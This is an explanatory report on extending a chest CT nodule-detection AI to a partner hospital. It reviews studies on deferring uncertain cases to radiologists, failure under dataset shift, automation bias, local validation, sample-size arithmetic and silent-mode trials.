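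The kind of error matters as well as the number. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) compared a single network with the average of two on 917 images of cervical cells. The averaged version made no errors in the most confident 72.8% of its answers, while the single network was error-free only in its most confident 18.3%. But when every answer was accepted, the averaged version missed 14 abnormal cells and the single network missed 10.

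Deferral rules often fail on images from a new source. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) set a cut-off so that 95% of accepted answers about retinal photographs would be right, then used it on two outside collections.

| Retinal photographs | Coverage | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Home data | 88% | 94.7% |
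| Outside collection JSIEC | 67% | 85.0% |
| Outside collection RFMiD | 59% | 66.5% |

The rule deferred more images from the outside collections, as it should have, but it deferred far too few of the images the tool got wrong.

A stricter cut-off cannot fix a confidence score that ranks errors badly. In *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026), a model was used to screen for diabetic eye disease that needs a specialist. On its home data, deferring 73 of 366 cases left no missed disease among the rest. On a second dataset, the same model left 519 missed cases after deferring about a fifth of the images, while a different model trained on that dataset left 72. The paper attributes the first model's result on the second dataset to weak ranking of errors, and says that poor calibration alone does not explain it.

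The first premise is therefore reasonable at hospital A, which can check it against its 1,000 scans that a panel has read. Hospital B has no such check until someone reads a sample of its scans, so the premise is only a guess there until then.

### Whether people do better on the deferred cases

Breast screening offers some evidence that radiologists do better than AI on images where the AI is uncertain, though those images may be harder for radiologists too. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a simulation by Verboom and colleagues using 41,469 past examinations from Utrecht. The simulation used the AI's decision when it was certain and the decision of the two radiologists who had originally read the mammograms when it was not. The AI's AUC was 0.96 on the examinations where it was certain and 0.87 on the rest.

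*AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that the AI found a smaller share of the cancers than radiologists did, at the same specificity, in examinations where it was uncertain. Where it was certain, its sensitivity of 85.4% was statistically indistinguishable from the radiologists' 88.9%. The uncertainty measure therefore identified cases where radiologists had an advantage over the AI. Dense breasts were more common among the uncertain examinations, so some of these cases were probably hard for radiologists too. All the images came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines.

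Studies like this one reuse decisions that radiologists made without AI. They assume that radiologists will decide the same way when they know the tool has deferred to them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 US clinicians. Each read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and chose treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They assessed the first three patients without AI. For the other six, half of the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions, and the other half saw "the model defers to you" in place of the incorrect predictions.

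The comparison covers the predictions the researchers marked for withholding, about 89% of which were wrong. Clinicians working alone treated these conditions correctly 62% of the time, while those who saw the predictions did so only 50% of the time. Hiding the predictions restored part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left more patients who needed treatment untreated than when working alone. The effect was strongest among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice.

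Participants had confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient was ill, but some may still have taken the missing prediction as a weak sign that the patient was healthy. The deferral message therefore needs testing at hospital B, because in lung screening leaving a disease untreated is the more serious mistake.

Jabbour and colleagues used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so they hid every wrong one. This favored deferral, because a real confidence score would leave many wrong predictions on the screen.

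### Over-reliance on the tool

A reviewer who sees the tool's answer may adopt it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, so these figures show how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine, and they may not match everyday practice.

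In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents who had put a breast finding in the correct category still changed the patient's management to follow a misleading AI risk estimate 19.4% of the time. A hospital that logged only the category would miss these changes.

Other groups rely on AI much less. In the pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The paper contrasts them with 223 dermatologists in a 2025 study, who mostly trusted their own judgement and followed correct advice more often than incorrect advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found over-reliance or similar biases in 10 of 57 studies, while in others clinicians distrusted the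 software or dismissed its alerts.

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found that AI assistance can lead pathologists into serious errors, and it recommends displaying the tool's confidence as a remedy. The evidence that this helps is thin. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians checked AI outlines of the disease. Those who could see the software's uncertainty took 39 seconds per case instead of 45 and rated their trust at 3.8 out of 5 instead of 3.2. Faster, more trusting review is an improvement only if the physicians still catch the errors. At a new site, the tool's confidence may be less reliable than at the original site, so displaying it could make review worse.

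A better safeguard is to withhold the output until the reader has recorded a finding. The reader can still change a correct answer to a wrong one afterwards, but there will be a record of the change.

### What errors and reviews cost

Even a good reviewer is worth calling only if the likely benefit exceeds the cost. Let p be the probability that the tool's answer is wrong, q the probability that the reviewer corrects a wrong answer, L the cost of an uncorrected error and c the cost of a review. Review is worthwhile when p × q × L is greater than c, or:

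p > c ÷ (q × L)

Suppose preventing one error is worth the effort of 20 reviews, and a reviewer corrects 80% of errors. Review is then worthwhile whenever the tool's chance of being wrong exceeds 6.25%. In the example of 1,000 scans, the home site's deferred scans are above this threshold, with 20% wrong, while its accepted scans are below it on average, with 5% wrong. At the new site, 19% of even the accepted scans are wrong. Under these assumptions, it is worth reviewing a fifth of the scans at the home site but all of them at the new site, where the tool would then save no work.

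The formula uses a single L for all errors, but some errors do more harm than others. At hospital A, dismissing a false mark takes seconds, while a missed nodule can delay a cancer diagnosis by a year. A hospital can allow for this by requiring more confidence for a "no nodule" result than for a "nodule" result.

Zhu (2026), in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, calls clinicians' attention the most expensive resource in the system and argues that software should interrupt them only when there is a reason to. Zhu particularly criticizes scores that measure how unusual an image is. Such scores flag odd but easy cases for review and miss confident errors on familiar but hard ones.

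### Whether there are enough readers

In the Utrecht simulation, a rule that used the AI's uncertainty reduced the share of examinations that needed two radiologists by 38%, to 61.9%, with almost the same recall and cancer detection rates as before. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that a rule that ignored uncertainty and sent only the highest AI scores to radiologists would have had to send 91.1% of examinations to match those rates. The saving in hours may be smaller than 38%, because the examinations that still need two radiologists are the harder ones.

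Google's retinal screening tool ran into trouble in Thailand because patients whose photographs it rejected had to see an eye specialist at another hospital. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes clinics where nurses photographed the eyes of people with diabetes. The tool rejected about a fifth of the photographs as unfit to grade, often because the rooms were too bright, and nurses complained that they could read some of these images themselves. Although these rejections were due to image quality rather than low confidence in a diagnosis, they still added to the referral queue.

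B is already short of radiologists. If it scans 40 chests a day, deferring 12% of them, as A does, would require about five second readings a day, and deferring 30% would require 12. When there are more deferred scans than the staff can handle, scans wait or readers hurry, and either can undo the benefit of deferring.

### A thyroid policy on a second dataset

The July 2026 study *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* tested a complete deferral policy on its original dataset and then on another one. Five networks score each image. If their scores disagree too much, as measured by mutual information, the image goes to a radiologist. Otherwise, the policy is to advise a biopsy if the probability of cancer is high, suggest no biopsy if it is low, and send the image to a radiologist if it is in between. In the main version, the researchers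 set the disagreement cut-off so that 80% of a development sample would pass the first step.

| The same 80% policy | Home data | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 5,000 | 614 |
| Share malignant | 71.5% | 38.4% |
| Sent to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| Malignant images given biopsy advice | 2,852 of 3,574 (79.8%) | 138 of 236 (58.5%) |
| Benign images given biopsy advice | 148 of 1,426 (10.4%) | 83 of 378 (22.0%) |
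| Biopsy advice that was right | 95.1% | 62.4% |

The 83.7% review rate that the study's abstract gives for the second dataset is not directly comparable with the 31.1% at the home site, because it comes from a stricter policy whose cut-off let only half of the development images through. When the same policy was applied to both datasets, the review rate roughly doubled at the second.

Cancer was much rarer in the second dataset, which by itself makes biopsy advice less reliable. The counts show how much of the fall this explains. If the policy had kept its home rates of 79.8% and 10.4%, the share of correct biopsy advice at the new prevalence would have been:

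(0.798 × 0.384) ÷ [(0.798 × 0.384) + (0.104 × 0.616)] = 83%

Prevalence alone would therefore have lowered the figure from 95% to about 83%. The rest of the fall, to 62%, came from a change in how the policy treated images of the same diagnosis. It recommended biopsy for more than twice the share of benign nodules and for a smaller share of cancers. Differences in the scanners, the patients, or how the nodules were marked before the images were cropped may be responsible.

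The doubled review rate gave some warning of trouble, but deferring more images did not compensate for the shift, and the policy's advice on the remaining images was much worse than before. The study also has no record of how radiologists would have read the deferred images, so it cannot show how many errors they would have corrected.

The size of the review queue was also hard to predict. Looser policies, meant to let 90% or 95% of images past the first step, sent about 74% of the second dataset to review, more than the 80% policy did. Each policy had its own probability cut-offs, and those of the looser policies classed more images as uncertain.

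### When the site is the problem

A low confidence score on one scan is a reason to look at that scan again. If a site suddenly has unusually many low scores, all of the tool's results there may be unreliable, including the high-confidence ones.

Suppose the tool reports low confidence on 12% of scans at hospital A and, using the same cut-off, on 60 of the first 200 scans at hospital B. If B's scans were like A's, B would expect about 24. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.12 × 0.88), or 4.6, so 60 is almost eight standard deviations too many. If the scans come from 200 different patients, the probability of a count this high by chance is less than one in a billion. B would probably have had a strong hint that its scans differed from A's after only 50 scans, when it would have seen about 15 low-confidence results instead of the expected six.

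B should have a second radiologist read the 60 scans, because each of those patients may have a wrong result. It should also pause the rollout, because the other 140 results, which this review would not check, come from the same tool and the same unfamiliar images. During the pause, B's radiologists read scans without the tool's marks while staff look for the cause of the low confidence. The sharp kernel is the obvious possible cause, but another is that B's patients have more small, faint nodules. Authority to order the pause is a matter for the hospitals' governance.

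If B's managers lowered the cut-off until only 12% of scans counted as low-confidence, staff could handle the review queue again, but they would lose the warning without having fixed the problem behind it. A rule that always defers a fixed share of a site's own scans has the same defect. B should therefore count low scores by A's original cut-off, whatever rule it uses to fill the review queue.

The alarm doesn't depend on confirmed diagnoses, so it can go off within days. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* instead tracks how often the model's prediction sets contain the correct answer. If that share collapses, as it did for the paper's kidney disease models, the operator has direct evidence that the model is failing. But the operator can't measure the share until someone has established the correct answer for enough patients.

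An alarm that detects a shift in the data without using diagnoses is a poor guide to how serious the problem is. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, the strength of the shift signal was almost unrelated to how badly the guarantees failed (a correlation of at most 0.19).

If low-confidence results don't increase at a new site, that proves even less. Nazarov and colleagues set their cut-off to accept 90% of patients, then tested it on three scanners left out of development. It accepted between 92.5% and 95.9%, so a smaller share of patients would have gone to review on the unfamiliar scanners. All the scanners belonged to one institution and may not have differed much. But in Soliman's comparison of kernels, nodule diameters changed and confidence did not, which shows that an image can change in a way that matters without any rise in low-confidence results.

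### Who reads, and what they see first

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, describes three ways radiologists can use AI: as an independent second reader, for triage, or to show them marks on the images as they read. Decision referral, a form of triage, is the most developed example of deferral to a human reviewer.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, used German screening data to simulate referring uncertain results to a radiologist. The AI clears examinations with very low scores, raises an alarm for very high ones and leaves the rest to a radiologist, who does not see its assessment. The researchers tested this approach at two sites that had supplied no training data.

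| Two unseen German sites | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was worse than the radiologist overall but better when it was confident, so the two together did better than either alone. The AI correctly cleared 63% of examinations. This is good evidence that its confidence can remain a useful signal at new sites, though these sites belonged to the same national programme and used the same three makes of machine. The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer, and it counted only cancers that screening had found. Vara, which makes the AI, paid for the study.

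The German PRAIM study then put Vara's software into routine use at 12 screening sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women. Radiologists still read every examination. The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as "normal" in the worklist before anyone had read them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert only if the radiologist judged the examination unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject it.

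Alerts were rare enough for radiologists to take seriously, appearing in 0.9% of examinations in the AI group. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and the accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 alerts seen. The median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations with an alert and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when using AI and 5.7 without it, with little difference in the recall rate.

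Some radiologists read examinations tagged "normal" in Vara's viewer and switched to other software for the rest, so the group read with AI contained easier cases. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but the study was not randomised. Radiologists read the tagged examinations faster, at a median of 16 seconds, but still found 20 cancers among them that an automatic "normal" result would have missed.

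Hospital B should copy the late alert, so that the first radiologist records a finding before the tool's marks appear. If the result has low confidence, the marks should stay hidden and a second radiologist should read the scan without seeing the first finding or the tool's output. Since the two hospitals share an archive, chest specialists at A could do some of these second readings. A third reader can settle disagreements, as on A's panel.

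B also needs a log. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision, along with every override. Comparing the first and final decisions shows how often clinicians corrected a mistake after seeing the AI result and how often they abandoned a right answer. B should also record the confidence score, the kernel and the scanner's software version, since the image headers explained the jump in recalls in Scotland.

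A log of deferred scans alone cannot show a silent failure, because nobody rechecks the confident results. B should also send a random sample of confident results to the second radiologist, unlabelled and mixed in with the deferred scans. A sample of 50 would contain nine or ten errors on average if 19% of the confident results were wrong, and two or three if 5% were wrong.

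## Validation needed before extending the tool to a partner facility

The tool may still need testing on scans from the invented hospital B, even though a regulator has cleared it, its maker has validated it, and hospital A has used it for two years. People use the word "validated" for three different kinds of test, and only one of them uses scans from B.

### Internal, external and local validation

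| | Scans used | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | From the hospitals that supplied the development data | Does the model work on new scans of the kind it learned from? |
| External validation | From any hospital that did not supply the development data | Does it still work somewhere else? |
| Local validation | From the site that will use the tool | Does it work here? |
| Regulatory clearance | Whatever evidence the maker submits | May the maker sell the tool for its stated use? |

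Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, explain that internal validation checks for overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data, while external validation checks whether performance carries over to other settings. They also count a test on later patients at the same hospital as external, but the partner facility would learn little from such a test if that hospital's scanners had not changed.

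If hospital A did not supply any development data, the test on its 1,000 panel-read scans is both a local validation for A and an external validation for everyone else, including B. Some publications also use the terms differently. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* tells hospitals to perform "internal validation" on their own cases, which here means local validation. B's managers should therefore check whose scans a test used rather than rely on its label.

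Most AI imaging products in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Soliman points out that this route does not require prospective clinical validation. In Europe, medical devices need a CE mark, but *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, advises hospitals to validate even CE-marked AI tools locally. The test data should reflect the hospital's own scan protocols and patients, and should be independent of the development data. Christoph Wald, a senior officer of the American College of Radiology, gives the same advice about FDA-cleared products in the college's *ACR Names University Hospital of Bern First International ARCH AI Site*.

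### Why success elsewhere is not enough

The managers know that the tool has been cleared and has produced good results at other hospitals. To conclude that it is fit for B, they also have to assume that those results will carry over and that an accurate tool will be useful there.

The clearance covers only the uses and inputs listed in the instructions for use, and nobody has yet compared B's scanners with those instructions. The good results may also be weaker evidence than they seem. Van Calster and colleagues criticize researchers for declaring a model "validated" because its AUC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, a criterion they say has no scientific basis.

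Van Calster and colleagues give three reasons why results may not carry over: patients differ, measurements differ, and both change over time. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. Every model tested had a higher AUC at the cancer centres.

Another example is a model that predicts deaths from COVID-19 in hospital. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries, and its average AUC was 0.77. But the 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result for a new group would probably fall, ran from 0.63 to 0.87. The model could therefore perform well or poorly at a new hospital, which the average alone doesn't show.

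Measurements can have an even larger effect. A model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays had an AUC of 0.78 in an internal test. When researchers compared fractured and unfractured patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner, the urgency of the request and other features of the hospital's process, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Most of the model's apparent performance had come from the patients' characteristics and the hospital's routines. Newer scanners at B would not justify confidence either, because a model can perform worse when measurements are better than those in its development data.

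Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no model is ever definitively validated, even after good results in dozens of places. They are right, but the same limit applies to local validation, because B's patients and scanners will also change. Consistent results at many varied hospitals still make success at B more likely, which is a good reason for B to test this tool before a less proven one.

Even an accurate flag is useful only if someone acts on it sensibly, and staff at different hospitals may respond to the same flag differently. B has too few radiologists, so the false marks that A's radiologists tolerate could delay other patients' reports there.

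### Whether local validation should replace external validation

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, go further and propose that every hospital test a model on its own data before using it and repeat the test regularly. They argue that researchers often choose external datasets for their availability, and that tests on those datasets cannot measure how local staff will use the results. They also cite a sepsis model from Epic, a US maker of patient-record software. After the model's performance at individual hospitals was criticized, Epic announced that it would tune the model to each hospital's patients.

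Their argument applies most clearly to models that use operational information, such as how a hospital delivers care. They doubt that a model that predicts readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. A nodule should look much the same in all three cities, so a tool that uses only images is more likely to transfer, although the hip fracture model shows that this is not guaranteed.

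One practical objection is that community hospitals often lack the money, physics support and standard protocols of academic centres, as Soliman notes. A small hospital may also see too few patients with the disease to measure a tool's sensitivity. Youssef and colleagues reply that even a small amount of local data can be valuable for adapting a model. That may be so, but a sample large enough to improve a model can still be too small to show that the model is safe.

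External tests also spare hospitals from testing bad tools. In Yu and colleagues' review of 86 algorithms, about a quarter lost at least 0.10 in measured performance on outside data. Without published results like these, each hospital would have to discover the problem itself, which would take weeks of expert reading.

Van Calster and colleagues want external validation at more sites, followed by a local test before use. This is the better policy because B can use external results to choose which tools to test, then use its own results to decide whether to adopt one.

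### One product on four manufacturers' machines

Some tools transfer well. Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, tested Mia, the same commercial product that recalled too many women in Scotland, on 275,900 past breast screening examinations from 177,882 women. The images came from three centres in England and one in Hungary, each using mainly one manufacturer's machines (Hologic, GE, Siemens or IMS Giotto). The researchers used thresholds fixed in advance on other patients' data.

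Mia's sensitivity and specificity on its own varied little across the three English centres (76.9% to 79.9% and 89.2% to 89.9%), but both were higher in Hungary (85.7% and 96.1%). When Mia replaced the second of two human readers in a simulation, the results for every manufacturer and site were no worse than those of two human readers, within a margin of 10%, on measures including recall rate, sensitivity and specificity.

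The simulation was a lenient test of the AI because a human decision settled every disagreement between Mia and the first reader. A false alarm from Mia therefore led to an extra arbitration, but not necessarily an extra recall. The share of examinations that needed arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. Even so, the estimated reduction in human workload was 30% to 45%.

Because each centre used one manufacturer's machines, the study cannot separate the effect of the machines from the effects of the patients or staff. But the three English results are so similar that a large machine effect is unlikely, unless other differences cancelled it out. Kheiron, which makes Mia, employed several of the researchers and paid for much of the work, although an outside company did the main statistical analysis.

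Mia's preset threshold failed on Scotland's newer Hologic model, although a screening service with Hologic machines might have taken this study as proof that Mia would work there.

### What radiology guidance asks for

Under the practice parameter that the American College of Radiology approved in 2026, practices should carry out local acceptance testing before deployment and track the results. According to the resolution before the College's council, the physicians who will use the tool should evaluate it on local data covering a variety of scanner manufacturers, models, protocols and levels of image quality. Where relevant, the data should include very low-dose images and images that other AI software has processed. For B, this means testing the tool on its 1 mGy scans as well as its clearest ones.

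The resolution also asks practices to agree beforehand on measures of acceptable performance, adapted to the relevant patients and types of examination. It sets no minimum number of scans or required sensitivity. It lets a practice run part of the test after releasing the tool to a few users.

Hospitals may soon have a stronger incentive to follow this guidance. *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that the American College of Radiology launched an accreditation programme in December. The programme will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027, and its assessments will cover local acceptance testing.

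The details are left to each hospital. A reasonable procedure for B would be:

1. Compare B's scan protocols with the instructions for use.
2. List every scanner, with its software version and reconstruction settings.
3. Write down the results that the tool must achieve.
4. Test the tool on stored scans, using a sound reference standard, and check the results in subgroups.
5. Run a silent-mode trial.
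6. Release the tool to a few radiologists.
7. Compare the results with the written criteria and decide.

### Checking settings and versions

B should compare its protocols with the manufacturers, slice thicknesses, kernels, doses and patient ages accepted in the instructions for use. This takes a few hours and may save months. If the instructions exclude sharp kernels, B can ask the tool's maker for evidence or send the tool a smoother reconstruction. If they don't list any kernels, B should ask the maker which ones it tested.

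The list of scanners has to include software versions because machines of one model can produce different images. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covers 498 machines, most of those in the UK breast screening programme, and reports a range of image-processing versions, processing settings and dose levels. A phrase like "Siemens scanners" can leave out these differences. The audit used image headers and did not measure how the differences affect any AI.

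Staff should also check the tool's documents. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, describe a system, installed at six Canadian institutions, for running AI models. When the team audited every model, it found that one information sheet named the wrong type of imaging and that some models lacked files they needed to run.

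### The retrospective test

For the retrospective test, B runs the tool on recent stored scans and compares its output with a reference standard. B should use scans made since the last change to a scanner or protocol, and take them from consecutive patients, because staff who pick scans by hand may leave out the difficult ones.

A panel like hospital A's would also suit hospital B, because one expert is not enough. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study in which seven radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52. To avoid annotation shift, B's panel should include readers from both hospitals and follow A's rule on the smallest spot that counts as a nodule.

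The panel should also see better images than the tool does, if B has them. For example, readers could use a smoother reconstruction of the same scan to find nodules that grain hides in the sharp version. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* describes a similar approach for chest X-rays in two countries. The researchers used CT scans of the same patients to confirm each finding, then had experts judge whether it was visible on the X-ray. The X-ray tool did best on obvious findings such as fractures and collapsed lungs, and less well on subtle ones. Its results also varied between centres, although all used the default threshold.

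A reference test has to be close in time to the scan. The chest X-ray study allowed up to 14 days between the X-ray and the CT for stable findings, but at most two days for those that can change quickly. Kadoury and colleagues describe a heart model that seemed less accurate when the comparison ultrasound took place more than two days later. The patients' hearts may have changed in the meantime, so some of the apparent errors may not have been model errors.

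As well as detection, B should score the size and type the tool gives each nodule, because a sharp kernel can distort both. It should also report results by scanner, kernel, nodule size and patient group, because a tool can do well overall without having been properly tested on every scanner. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* describes a test of an Aidoc product at Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London. The product looks for blood clots in the lungs on scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. The paper reports high sensitivity and specificity across 5,042 patients. But only 9% of the examinations came from a Philips scanner, and the tool flagged just five of those, so the overall result is weak evidence of how well it works on that scanner.

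### How many scans the test needs

The number of scans with a nodule limits how precisely B can measure sensitivity. The usual formula is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here n is the number of scans with the disease, p is the expected sensitivity and d is the acceptable margin of error. The figure 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. If B expects a sensitivity of 90% and wants to measure it to within 5 percentage points:

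n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² = 138.3, or 139 scans with a nodule

To find that many, B has to collect far more scans. The table assumes that B scans 40 chests on each working day.

| Prevalence | Consecutive scans for one overall estimate | Time at B | Scans for separate estimates on three scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,390 | 7 weeks | 4,170 |
| 1% | 13,900 | 70 weeks | 41,700 |

If nodules are as common at B as at A, the overall estimate is feasible. The 1% row is closer to cancer screening, or to a hospital that wants to measure how many cancers the tool finds. Specificity is much easier to measure. For an expected specificity of 80%, the same formula gives 246 scans without a nodule, and every row of the table includes more than that.

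Published advice gives similar numbers. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller group, here the scans with a nodule. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a breast screening study needs 150 to 200 cancers in each subgroup for a margin of 5 points. They estimate that this requires 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, which seems too low, because at the detection rate in their data, about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, it would take 19,000 to 25,000.

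Hospitals often use smaller samples. In *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a radiologist at a Swedish hospital recalls that the team reviewed "a hundred or up to a thousand cases" before going live. At 10% prevalence, 100 scans would contain about ten nodules, and finding all ten would be weak evidence of high sensitivity.

Suppose B tests the tool on 30 scans with a nodule and the tool misses none. If its true miss rate were 10%, the chance of this result would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A miss rate above 10% is therefore unlikely, but a rate just under 10% remains possible. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly the highest miss rate still compatible with a perfect result. This is 10% for 30 cases, and B would need 60 cases without a miss to lower it to 5%.

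B should measure its sample size in scans rather than nodules, because errors cluster within patients. Soliman's 21 public scans contained 126 nodules, but ten of those were in one scan, and the detector missed all ten. Without that scan, the measured sensitivity would have been 49% instead of 45%.

The right pass mark also depends on the sample size. Suppose B uses 139 scans with a nodule and requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to be at least 85%. A tool with a true sensitivity of 90% would fail about half the time by chance. If the requirement were 80%, the same tool would pass more than nine times in ten. If B cannot accept a sensitivity as low as 80%, it needs more scans.

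### What a small site can do

A hospital with few cases can enrich its sample with scans known to show the disease. B could test the tool on 139 scans with a nodule and 250 without, instead of 1,390 consecutive scans. The panel would then have 389 scans to read. B could still estimate sensitivity and specificity from this sample, but enrichment distorts the predictive values. With A's accuracy, the tool would correctly flag 125 scans and wrongly flag 50, so 71% of its flags would be right. At 10% prevalence, the true figure is 33%.

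The choice of extra cases can also bias the sensitivity estimate. If staff search old reports for the word "nodule", they will find only nodules that a radiologist has already noticed, which are probably easier for the tool to detect too. B can reduce this bias by having the panel read a random sample of scans whose reports mention no nodule.

Small hospitals can pool their scans, preferably with others that use the same scanners and kernels. A's scans would not help, because the question is how the tool handles B's images. A pooled result is an average and can hide one hospital's poor result, so the partners should also look at each site's figures, even if the samples are too small for firm conclusions.

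Paired scans can reveal a difference with fewer patients than separate groups would need. Suppose B reconstructs 100 scans that contain a nodule with both a smooth and a sharp kernel, and the tool flags 90 of the smooth versions but only 82 of the sharp ones. If nine scans were flagged only in the smooth version and one only in the sharp version, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time if the kernel had no effect. If the same totals came from two separate groups of 100 patients, a difference at least this large would occur about 10% of the time (p = 0.10).

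Phantom scans can reveal gross failures. *Performance Evaluation of Four Deep Learning-Based CAD Systems and Manual Reading* compares four nodule detection programs on a chest phantom at three doses and with several reconstructions. At the lowest dose, one program and the human readers, who used ordinary cross-sections, missed a solid nodule that was still clear in a three-dimensional view.

Soliman proposes an even cheaper test for community hospitals, which needs no data from the scanner manufacturer. Staff degrade public scans by computer and see how the tool's results change. In the trial run, simulating 5 mm slices cut the detector's sensitivity from 45.2% to 26.2%, while simulating 3 mm slices lowered it only to 41.3%. A hospital could use this test to identify which settings deserve attention, but not to conclude that the tool is safe, because simulated images only approximate its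 own.

Software can also extract labels from existing radiology reports, which saves the panel's time. Assess-AI, the American College of Radiology's registry for monitoring AI tools, uses a language model to do this. But these labels include any mistakes the radiologists made. In the London study, Aidoc's software found 11 cases of lung clots that were not recorded in the original reports. With labels taken from those reports, these 11 correct flags would have counted as false alarms. Reports can also omit the same nodules that the tool misses, so B should not rely on report labels to measure sensitivity, though it could use them to find scans for the panel.

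Prevalence is easier to deal with. The American College of Radiology also offers a calculator that predicts how a commercial AI product will behave at a given prevalence, according to its *ACR-Backed Lung Cancer Research Bill Sent to President*. A calculation from prevalence alone would help B plan its workload, but it would not account for the effect of B's kernel.

### The silent-mode trial

Stored scans cannot show whether the tool will work in B's daily routine. In a silent-mode trial, the tool processes live scans while radiologists work as usual without seeing its output. Such a trial can test accuracy on incoming cases, speed, technical reliability and compatibility with the hospital's data (*High Time for Pathology AI*). The trial cannot directly show whether the tool saves time, because nobody is using the results.

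Routing problems are common. At the Montreal Heart Institute, Kadoury and colleagues recorded 607 AI jobs in about six weeks, of which 92 (15%) failed. Each time, the system had retrieved an examination without the type of images the model needed. Staff could see this because their worklist shows a reason whenever a model does not run. If B's display showed nothing, a radiologist could mistake a scan the tool had never processed for one without nodules.

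A silent-mode trial can quickly measure how often the tool flags scans, but measuring sensitivity takes much longer. In four weeks, B would collect about 800 scans. If the tool flagged 27% of them, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, small enough to distinguish this rate from the 34% in the earlier invented example. But only about 80 scans would show a nodule, so the margin for a sensitivity of 90% would be almost 7 points.

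Breast screening services face the same limit on a larger scale. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's AI silently at 12 London sites for about two months. The 9,266 examinations they collected included only 73 cancers. This was enough data to show that the AI recalled too many women, but not to compare its accuracy between groups of women.

Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, ran Mia silently in South Birmingham for eight months. The human readers recalled 416 women, of whom 78 had cancer. The researchers reviewed the cases on which Mia and the readers disagreed and those that both recalled. This uses experts' time efficiently, but it leaves out cancers that both Mia and the readers missed. B should also review a random sample of scans on which the tool and the radiologist both found nothing.

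The results can also help configure the tool. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how British researchers ran a chest X-ray tool silently before clinical use. They used the findings to choose its settings and to prepare a safety case, a document that argues from evidence that a system is acceptably safe.

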